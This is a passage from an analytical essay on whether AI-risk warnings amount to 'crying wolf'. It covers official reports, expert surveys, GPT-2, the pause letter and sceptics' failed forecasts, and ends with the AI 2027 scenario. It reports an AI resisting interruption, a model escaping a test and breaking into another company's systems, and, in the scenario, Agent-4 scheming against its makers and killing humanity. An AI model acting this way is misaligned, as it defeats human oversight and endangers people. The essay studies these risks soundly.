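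According to MIRI, the report also cites a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and a colleague on the errors and lessons of famous AI predictions. The officials called existing forecasts highly uncertain but still recommended repeating surveys of experts often enough to see whether opinion was changing. One survey they described had found that half of AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, 24 years after the report.

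They also asked researchers what signs would tell the government that general AI was getting close. The researchers described three kinds. The first was a single system handling a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the routine cleaning in a house. The second was a single method working in areas that had each needed their own. The third was a solution to a specific technical problem, most often how to apply what a machine has learned in one area to another. Within about seven years, language models showed a good deal of the second and third, but nobody had yet built a robot that could do all the routine cleaning in a house.

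President Obama was similarly relaxed. In an interview with *Wired*, he said it was prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. He thought that if it took "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. He evidently gave the estimates little weight, but he didn't mention any that had failed.

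### What outsiders told the White House

MIRI chose its extracts from the public comments, so they aren't a fair sample, but they show objections that people sent to the government.

The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient and have a will of their own. Arthur Samuel had given Wiener nearly the same answer in 1960, and both answers have the same weakness. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, objected that nobody had quantified the risk, and wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

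The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It attributed the publicity to prominent people from other disciplines, and to successes in narrow tasks like Go that gave a false impression of general intelligence. It didn't want "false perceptions of threat" to curtail AI research, a scientific opinion in which AI researchers also had a professional interest. But the same submission gave a warning much like Wiener's, that automated systems can act faster, and on a much larger scale, than people can monitor. The AAAI asked the government to consider limiting their speed and scale in some settings.

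Only the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group came close to the cry-wolf argument. It described "waves of exaggerated optimism and pessimism" about AI and called both harmful. But even its example of the harm began with inflated promises, which lead people to expect too much of AI. Their inevitable disappointment then turns them against the field and reduces innovation.

People who worried about AI didn't defend the old forecasts either. When Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, brought up Good's 1965 paper, he discussed its attempt to value an ultraintelligent machine using John Maynard Keynes's value as the unit, not its forecast. Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics, including how to stop a machine from resisting human interruption and how to stop it from taking its objective too literally.

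Two months later the administration published a second report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), on jobs. The Council of Economic Advisers and four other offices contributed to it. Wiener's warning about jobs had missed its deadline by almost fifty years, yet it got a whole report, while his undated warning about control got a few paragraphs in the first. This is the opposite of what we would expect if missed deadlines had made officials stop listening. But voters care about jobs and economists already had data on them, which could easily have outweighed the effect of a missed date.

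### Stanford and the British parliament

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, a project to assess AI at intervals, published its first report in 2016. As quoted in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It explained that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to soon. It contrasted this with the "more fantastic predictions" then appearing in the popular press.

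The finding that the threat was not imminent doesn't contradict Bostrom, who didn't think it was imminent either. The finding is also not fully independent of the one from 2009. Horvitz explained in Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the study grew out of the AAAI panel, so counting the two as separate groups of experts who happened to agree would be a mistake.

British MPs were more receptive. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on the same day as the main White House report, after receiving 67 written submissions and hearing from 12 witnesses. The committee wrote that people still disagreed about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible. It then quoted, without rebuttal, the warning by Hawking and his co-authors against dismissing the idea.

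The committee's introduction covered the field's past in one sentence, which said that AI had gone through periods of optimism and progress followed by setbacks. The next paragraph was about AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten the champion Lee Sedol at Go. The MPs mentioned the setbacks as background to recent success, not as evidence that the latest optimism or fear would prove wrong too. They didn't dismiss the alarm about jobs either. They noted that such worries had "persisted for centuries", but still spent a chapter on them and criticised the government for failing to prepare workers.

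The people who warned about AI risk probably had some influence on the committee's main recommendation. Bostrom's institute and three similar organisations had jointly suggested a commission like the one in which Mary Warnock examined the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. Nesta, an innovation charity, also wanted a commission. The MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study the ethical, social and legal questions, but thought it too soon for sector-wide regulation. On safety, the committee also mentioned work by Google DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch", meant to let people interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid interruption.

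The committee's acting chair, Tania Mathias, was more reassuring in public. She told UKTN (2016) that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*, though she added that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact".

The House of Lords appointed its own committee in June 2017. One of its members, writing in SCL's *AI*, described the remarks of Musk and Hawking as part of the background to the inquiry. But the peers wrote in the summary of *AI in the UK* (House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2018) that they had discussed superintelligent machines and thought the real risks were "more mundane". The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, presented the report as a plan for Britain to lead the world in ethical AI (UK Parliament, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee*, 2018).

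The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, thought the Lords had left out too much, but admitted that Bostrom was partly responsible. He hadn't discussed the danger when he testified to them, although his institute's written evidence did. A separate parliamentary group, the APPG for Future Generations, later heard from him and Edward Felten, a former White House technology official, on that subject, according to its *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*.

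### An argument over 25 years

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had been on the AAAI panel, criticized Bostrom in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016. Bostrom had relied on surveys of experts, so Etzioni ran his own. He asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". He called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

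Stuart Russell had taken part in the survey and was annoyed to be counted among the unworried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. People can expect something to happen in forty years and still be afraid of it, as many are of climate change. They added that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

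Bostrom had asked his respondents about harm, and more than half gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That is better evidence on the question than Etzioni's, but the 15% is not an estimate of extinction risk, because it includes outcomes that are merely bad.

Dafoe and Russell then listed Alan Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky as people who had pointed to the risk, and wrote that to their knowledge none of them had ever claimed that superintelligent AI was imminent. But in 1970 Good had estimated that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive in about 1994. That was 24 years away, just inside the horizon Etzioni considered foreseeable.

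In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He repeated that scientists should assess the risk with data, and wrote that the White House report had eased his concern about how the media presented Bostrom's work. He did not cite earlier failed predictions as a reason to doubt AI risk, though he had a good opportunity to do so.

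The only failed forecast cited in the exchange counted against the sceptics. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Dafoe and Russell used the story to argue that it is safer to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it. They picked this example because it suited their argument, just as other people pick the failed forecasts of Minsky and Herbert Simon.

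### What made a journalist doubt

Journalists often connected AI risk with science fiction. When *The New York Times* put the AAAI panel on its front page in 2009, the blogger at Computational Complexity thought the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". The *Independent* article started from a film. In a later master's thesis at the London School of Economics, Horvathova analysed a selection of British news articles about AI as an existential risk and explored how such coverage overlaps with science fiction. Close readings like this can show how journalists framed the subject, but not how many readers or editors disbelieved it, or why.

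In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, expecting to hear about global health and farm animals. Most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI risk, and the main panel included Bostrom, Russell and Musk. He wrote an article for *Vox* worrying that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a valuable movement. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he called this a mistake and tried to work out why he had made it.

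He remembers that only a small community seemed to take the danger seriously. He had thought that if it were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, as climate scientists did, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He was also biased against anything that sounded like "futurism". He could think about self-driving cars because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people required too many leaps of imagination.

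Matthews doesn't list failed forecasts among his reasons for being sceptical in 2015. He mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists from the 1990s, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong, but he offers them as a reason for care now, not as something that put him off then. Memory is unreliable after eleven years, and he now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he has some reason to be kind to the people he once criticised. Still, he had no obvious motive to hide a missed deadline, since citing one would have made his old scepticism look more reasonable.

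He took the silence of mainstream scientists as evidence that there was little to worry about. Some of that silence may have come from embarrassment over the failed promises of the 1960s. If so, those promises helped persuade him, though as an outsider he may never have thought about them.

He now trusts the people who worried about AI early on much more, partly because their recent forecasts have done well. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted most of what AI would do in 2025, though they expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026 seemed far too high in 2024, but by Matthews's account actual investment was on track to reach $650–700 billion. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a correct forecast raises a listener's trust far more than a wrong one lowers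 it. But these forecasts were about how fast AI would improve and how much companies would spend on it, so they are weaker evidence about whether it will kill anyone. Similarly, a forecast that gets the date wrong is weak evidence that AI is safe in that respect.

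## The charge of crying wolf, 2023–2026

After chatbots became popular, it became common to answer warnings about AI by pointing to earlier warnings that had failed. Hardly anyone in government had done this in 2016. At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He thought people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

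At the same event, the investor Sarah Guo argued more broadly that people have feared every new technology, and that even trains and electricity once seemed like "the end of the world". Her argument is about human nature, and she could make it even if nobody had ever warned about AI. Roose's charge depends on there having been false alarms about AI systems, so anyone who repeats it should be able to name some.

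### Trains, famines and black holes

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made Guo's charge at greater length in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He wrote that fear of AI belongs to a long line of panics and that every earlier one was mistaken. The *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but obesity rose instead. In the early 1970s other writers thought the earth could not support four billion people, but it now has eight billion. People have expected machines to destroy employment since the Luddites.

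Lewis doesn't cite a single failed forecast about AI taking control. He assumes the warnings are false and asks only why people make them. He blames memories of the nuclear threat, a loss of faith in democratic government, and the competition for attention online. One of his examples weakens his case. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. Covid-19 arrived within about a year and, by Lewis's figure, killed seven million people in three years. The pundit overstated the toll, but a government that had prepared on that advice would have benefited.

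In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot likewise judged the AI apocalypse "no different than the ones of yesteryears" and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties than as a guide to policy.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who takes AI risk seriously, checked Guo's examples in early 2025. She found Victorian doctors who thought the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers who feared overhead wires after a telegraph lineman died among them. She found nobody who had expected trains or electricity to end the world. A closer parallel was the Large Hadron Collider, which a man in Hawaii sued to stop in 2008 because he thought it would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but physicists agreed there was no danger. She found no similar consensus about AI.

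The millennium bug is a different case. Programmers knew what the fault was and how to fix it, and they spent years doing so. Hastings-Woodhouse credits their work for the uneventful New Year that made the warnings look silly.

She admits that her quick search was not exhaustive. But even if she missed an earlier prediction that a technology would kill everyone, she is right that few past scares came from leading experts on the technology. Guo's charge still has some force. A listener who knows only that some people are frightened of a new machine should expect them to be wrong, because such people usually have been. That record becomes a poor guide once the listener knows something about the machine. Every list of past panics will also show that humanity survived, however large the risks were, because nobody would be left to compile a list that included a correct warning of extinction.

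### The search for a failed prediction

Hastings-Woodhouse then looked for the false alarms behind Roose's charge. She collected published accusations, including an opinion piece in *Forbes* and several social media posts, and found that none cited a failed prediction. Some critics had treated a demand for regulation as a forecast of disaster. She also asked her followers on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and got nothing that met her standard.

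Hastings-Woodhouse did get some less clear-cut cases. One person told her that the protest group Stop AI had once claimed that any model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations risked causing sudden extinction, and had later removed the claim from its website. She couldn't confirm this but didn't find it surprising. The Future Society, a more established organisation, had proposed strict rules in 2023 for models above the same threshold because they might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released such a model to the public. She thought this threshold was a mistake that helped critics, though it wasn't a prediction.

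Other critics accused Geoffrey Hinton of crying wolf. In 2023 he had said that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot be proved wrong until 2043.

Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and many of them already agreed with her. Her standard was also strict, so an advocate could leave the public expecting disaster any day and still pass if he never gave a date. She didn't mention Vernor Vinge's 1993 warning, whose thirty years ran out in 2023, though his wider range lasts until 2030. Her finding is therefore more convincing for warnings about recent models than for the whole history of the subject.

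She also set a deadline of her own, which falls in about 2035. If AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, she wrote, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf.

### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

People who cite a specific false alarm often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first withheld. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that OpenAI declared it "too dangerous to release" and that the industry scoffed.

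That phrase does not appear in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The researchers wrote that they had "concerns about malicious applications", and listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam. They didn't suggest that the model might escape control or kill anyone. They called their decision an experiment and said they weren't sure it was right. They knew that other groups could reproduce the model, and mainly hoped to gain time for a discussion. People remember a much stronger warning than the one OpenAI gave, as they do with Norbert Wiener's from 1950.

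OpenAI then released the model in stages. The first version was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, and the complete model came out in November 2019. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which is the best support for calling the episode a false alarm.

Some of the tests did support the original worry. Readers gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text, but considered this too inaccurate to use alone. For example, if the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing and one article in a hundred was fake, then out of 1,000 articles it would catch nine or ten fakes and wrongly flag about fifty articles written by people.

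EFF, a digital rights group, made a better criticism at the time than most people have since. It left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

An uneventful release is weak evidence about whether the delay was sensible. If a company delays every model that has a 10% chance of doing serious harm, nine in ten delays will turn out to be unnecessary, even if the company's estimates are perfect. But the public sees the uneventful releases and not the estimates.

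### What the pause letter asked for

The letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) is the other usual example. More than 31,000 people signed it, including John Hopfield, who invented an important kind of neural network. They asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

In its most alarming passage, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether people should develop minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It gave no date and didn't claim that GPT-4 or its successor would cause a catastrophe. The letter raised an alarm without making a forecast, so it can't be counted as a failed prediction.

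The signatories did choose the threshold, though, and that choice is open to criticism. The companies ignored them and released far more powerful models than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. Signatories can reply that they wanted safety rules in place before the dangerous systems arrived. That is reasonable, but it would justify a pause at almost any level of ability and doesn't explain why companies should have paused in March 2023.

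### After GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared to an expert with a doctorate in every subject. Many users found it disappointing. That weekend David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", using a mocking name for people who expect AI to destroy humanity (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

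The full post, in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), is more careful than that line suggests. Sacks wrote that the doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were good at different things. He saw five strong American companies competing, and considered this much safer than control by one company or government. He added that the situation "could change". The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post, although he was pleased with GPT-5.

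Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further, saying that the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) was "now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks had described a real prediction, and the close race did count against one version of it, in which a small team suddenly pulls far ahead of everybody else. But he didn't name anyone who had expected this by August 2025. In the usual argument, progress becomes explosive only after AI can do most AI research itself, and even the AI 2027 scenario, known for its early dates, placed that step later, so a close race beforehand doesn't test the argument. Fifteen months after Sacks's claim, there was some sign of the process he had ruled out. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving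 at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

The people Sacks had mocked replied in *MIT Technology Review* that December. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed twenty people who study or advocate AI safety, and Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reprints the opening of his report. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". Others were more conciliatory, and most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time."

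Stuart Russell told Lovely that the case for worry "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that even if AGI were thirty years away, many more people should be working on the problem. She added that experts used to expect AGI in many decades and now mostly expected it within twenty years, so a small delay hardly changed the picture. These are good answers for Russell and Toner, but they are less help to anyone who had used a very early date to demand immediate action, because their case depended on the date.

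Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, seven months before the disappointment over GPT-5, so that disappointment can't have started the American government's turn against AI safety. Still, Lovely's interviewees worried that Washington was overreacting to short-term failures, and Kokotajlo thought that policy was getting worse.

Sacks soon moved on to other arguments. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November he blamed the public's dislike of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex". In January, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. He wouldn't have needed to explain why so many people seemed to agree with the doomers if failed predictions had destroyed their credibility.

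### Did the warnings help the companies?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, wants society to work much harder on AI safety, but he thinks the people who warned most loudly made things worse. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that they believed the industry's claims about how close AGI was and repeated them with the authority of independent critics. He says this gave the AI companies free publicity, helped to make them rich, and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival.

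Marcus's main example is from 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that operate without human supervision. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, rejected the conditions and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive partly because of the hype. He also fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive".

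Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the doomers' predictions wrong "nearly without exception". In that passage, Mock faults the doomers for treating politicians as sensible players in a game and failing to imagine what someone like Hegseth would do with the technology, not for missing a date.

Marcus's account is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much the warnings mattered, because AI companies also had products that people paid for, and armies want any technology that looks useful. Marcus says only that the hype "perhaps in part" explains Hegseth's behaviour. If he is right, the trouble was that investors and officials believed the doomers about how powerful AI would be but ignored them about how dangerous it was.

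Marcus also provides the clearest example of a critic using an old alarm about a model to cast doubt on a new one. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking. When the company later began selling a version with added safeguards, Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle", and he reminded readers of GPT-2.

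The evidence was much stronger this time. The Decoder pointed out that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. The law firm CMS conceded in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that sceptics would see a publicity stunt. But it warned against dismissing the danger, because the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model and confirmed that it could carry out multi-stage attacks.

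The comparison with GPT-2 didn't prevent a political response either. By June, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the reaction to Mythos was pushing American policy towards tighter central control of powerful systems. Officials didn't need to rely on Anthropic's record, because they could arrange for its claim to be tested.

### Scorn in September 2026

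On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Stanciuc (2026) reported the exchange the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

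*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread reached 169 million views, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation from OpenAI over safety had received, and that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Earlier alarms may have affected the subject's credibility, but they had not stopped people from paying attention to it.

Coxon's sentence contains a date, but it only describes what some people believe could happen, so humanity's survival to 2031 would not make it false. Many of his critics answered a bolder claim than the one he made. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, put "by 2030" in the headline.

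Marcus accepted Coxon's testimony about what people at the companies think, and defended him against false stories about his career. But he objected that nobody had explained how a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, even if it wanted to take over. He thought AI researchers had no special knowledge of war or how the wider world works.

Ball also believed Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but thought journalists had not challenged them enough. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Ball cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On this view, the incident was a security failure, not a machine out of control. It could be both, because people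 who worry about AI expect careless engineers to be part of the problem.

A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball observed that the claims were not new, and mentioned Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's "regular prophecies". He complained that the industry had been setting the terms of the debate for years, but didn't say that either man had been proved wrong.

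In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) blamed the way AI researchers talk about the danger. Hubinger had mentioned a chance of human extinction as if it were a fun fact about his colleagues. Buck Shlegeris had written, in a long post full of dry qualifications, that there was perhaps a 20% chance AI would end normal life within a year. Wennerberg thinks most people would be out of their minds with fear if they believed such a thing, so they find it hard to believe that these researchers mean it. This doesn't bear on whether the researchers are right, but it is a good explanation of why an honest warning might fail to convince even if no earlier forecast had failed.

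They do play a part in Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). The conservative site's editors set Coxon's sentence beside Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve during the next decade. They also quoted President Carter's 1977 warning about oil and a 2018 line, which they attributed to the climate activist Greta Thunberg, that climate change will wipe out humanity unless people stop using fossil fuels within five years.

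None of these three warnings was about AI. Ehrlich's forecast failed outright. Carter said only that the world "could" use up its known oil reserves by the end of the next decade. The Thunberg line sets a five-year deadline for ending fossil fuel use but gives no date for the end of humanity.

### Which failures critics cite

Thirteen recent critics, some of them from the opening discussion of AI risk and disbelief, support their case by citing some kind of earlier failure:

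| What the critic cites | Critics | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly scares or promises from before 2000 | Guo, Lewis, Issues & Insights, Mueller, Palladium, Cappelli | 6 |
| Recent forecasts or warnings about AI | Roose, Sacks, Krishnan, Mock | 4 |
| Recent claims by technology companies and their leaders | Marcus, Jones | 2 |
| A recent climate forecast | Trump | 1 |

Nearly half of them cite examples from before 2000, but those examples concern famines, wars and household robots. The table's examples don't include I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky or Hans Moravec, whose predicted dates for thinking machines passed or seemed to pass. The sample is small and hand-picked, and there are exceptions outside it, such as Pessimists Archive, which criticized Wiener.

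The biggest exception is The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, whose web address is a pun on the boy who cried wolf. It has eighteen entries from 2017 or earlier, and ten of those date from before 2000. Most of the archive's predictions, however, were optimistic rather than warnings.

### What governments did meanwhile

Several governments became more interested in AI risk, which suggests that the charge of crying wolf did not do great damage. California's SB 53, which Lovely calls the first major American AI safety law, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

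On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is Good's old argument. Burnham plans to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

None of these measures would stop a company from building a dangerous system. The two state laws mostly require paperwork, and Burnham has so far proposed principles rather than a British law. Such measures are easier for governments to adopt than a pause, so they are weak evidence that officials expect a catastrophe. Still, it would be odd for a government to do even this much about a danger it had learned not to take seriously. Washington remains divided, since Trump dismissed fears of extinction in the same month that Coxon resigned.

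Public opinion is harder to judge. Jones complains that crying wolf has left people unsure what to believe, but also cites Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of the public supported regulation. People can want AI regulated because of fraud or lost jobs, so this figure doesn't measure how many fear extinction. The Future of Life Institute collected about 134,000 signatures for a 2025 statement demanding a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it. That is more than four times as many as the pause letter has. But signatories are self-selected, so the total doesn't show whether the wider public was becoming more or less worried.

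### When sceptics get it wrong

Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It happened in July 2025. Williams contrasts this forecast with Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well.

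Giving a very low probability to something that then happens, as those forecasters did, should reduce trust more than giving 20% to something that doesn't. Suppose a listener is evenly split between those forecasters and a rival who put the chance of the medal at 20%. When the medal is won, her confidence in the forecasters should fall from 50% to about 10%. If Shlegeris's year passes without the event he warned of, someone evenly split between his 20% and a critic's 2% should lower her confidence in him only to 45%.

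Williams is also a sceptic, though he accepts that AI is improving fast. He doubts that it will soon make itself superintelligent and transform the world within a few years, partly because extraordinary things rarely happen. The best objections he knows of concern speed and scale, suggesting that self-improvement will be slower and its effects more gradual than the enthusiasts and doomers expect. But he thinks both groups are right about the direction of change. He says that the length of software task an AI system can complete has been doubling every three to four months since 2024, and that a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

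This is a useful correction to the charge of crying wolf because it separates being premature from being wrong. But anyone could safely have predicted at almost any time since 1950 that AI would become much more capable, and being right about that doesn't show that the machines will be dangerous. Williams's stronger point is that the sceptics' arguments aren't conclusive, so societies have to allow in their decisions for the possibility that the people he affectionately calls crazy are right.

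Marcus's claims have held up less well. In an essay from the summer of 2025, he wrote that forecasts of AGI within two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". It is too early to say whether he was right about that. But he also saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists and technologists at anything except menial work such as completing code, and that view became hard to defend once AI began proving famous conjectures.

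The Argument looked back at predictions for 2025 and remarked on how badly people had done when they forecast from their feelings about AI. People who hated AI tended to assume it wouldn't matter economically.

Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* is the most thorough test of a single sceptic's predictions. Zitron is a writer and podcaster who argues that the AI industry is a sham, and Luu had seen him cited more widely than any other AI sceptic. To avoid picking only the worst examples, Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions, then read the posts it linked to and dropped untestable predictions.

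Luu found that Zitron's predictions were generally wrong and that the reasoning behind them was no better. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% the following year. He also wrote that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that the chief executive should be fired, but the app reached 750 million. Luu was fair about the doubtful cases. A hostile critic had counted OpenAI's survival as a miss, but Zitron had written that the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money.

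These mistakes don't seem to have hurt Zitron much. He still has a large following, and some of his defenders say he is early rather than wrong, as people also say of the singularity forecasters. Others told Luu that AI models hadn't improved since 2023 or 2024. Luu found the same loyalty elsewhere. Ray Kurzweil's admirers say 86% of a set of his predictions were accurate, but Luu's own count gave 7%. Ehrlich was still warning of overpopulation in 2015, when he said his language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

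So a speaker can keep his audience through a long run of failed predictions, whether he predicts disaster, paradise or no change at all. Luu thinks hardly anybody checks. But people outside that audience may still not believe him, and Luu also describes careful readers who try Zitron once, notice the errors and stop listening. If officials and scientists behave like those readers, a speaker who gives a false alarm or a false reassurance could lose the listeners who matter most to policy even as his audience grows.

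However, the two kinds of mistake are not exposed equally often. Each year that passes without a catastrophe, people can again mock those who warned of extinction. Sceptics who predict that AI won't win a medal or earn much money can also be proved wrong within a year or two. But the most important reassurance, that AI will not kill everyone, can't be proved wrong while anyone is alive.

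## Giving a year to an uncertain event: the AI 2027 scenario

Unlike most recent warnings, AI 2027 has a year in its title. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to take over its own development, but they also thought this would probably happen later, which many readers never noticed.

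### What happens in the scenario

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. He wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a top competitive forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more fun to read. The team wrote the first few months, asked what would happen next, and continued in this way to the end. They scrapped the draft and started again many times.

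Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional American company called OpenBrain.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents order food and write code, but unreliably |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster |
| Mid-2026 | China starts merging its AI research into one national effort |
| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's best model |
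| March 2027 | A new model is better at coding than any person |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and has goals its makers didn't intend |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence |
| 2028–2029 | Robots build factories that build more robots |
| 2030 | In one ending, AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon |

"AI 2027" adds a timetable to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and tries to estimate how much each step would speed up AI progress. In the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders in March 2027, each working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is not the only bottleneck. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of progress every week.

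The story splits into two endings that autumn, after an employee leaks evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers. A committee of officials and company managers votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and switches to a safer design that works.

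Lifland and his co-authors thought the race ending was more likely. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said they had worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. They also tried to write a slowdown that didn't depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but couldn't make one seem realistic. In the race ending, a misaligned AI kills everyone. Lifland put the chance of that happening at less than 50%, and said many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

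### Why the title says 2027

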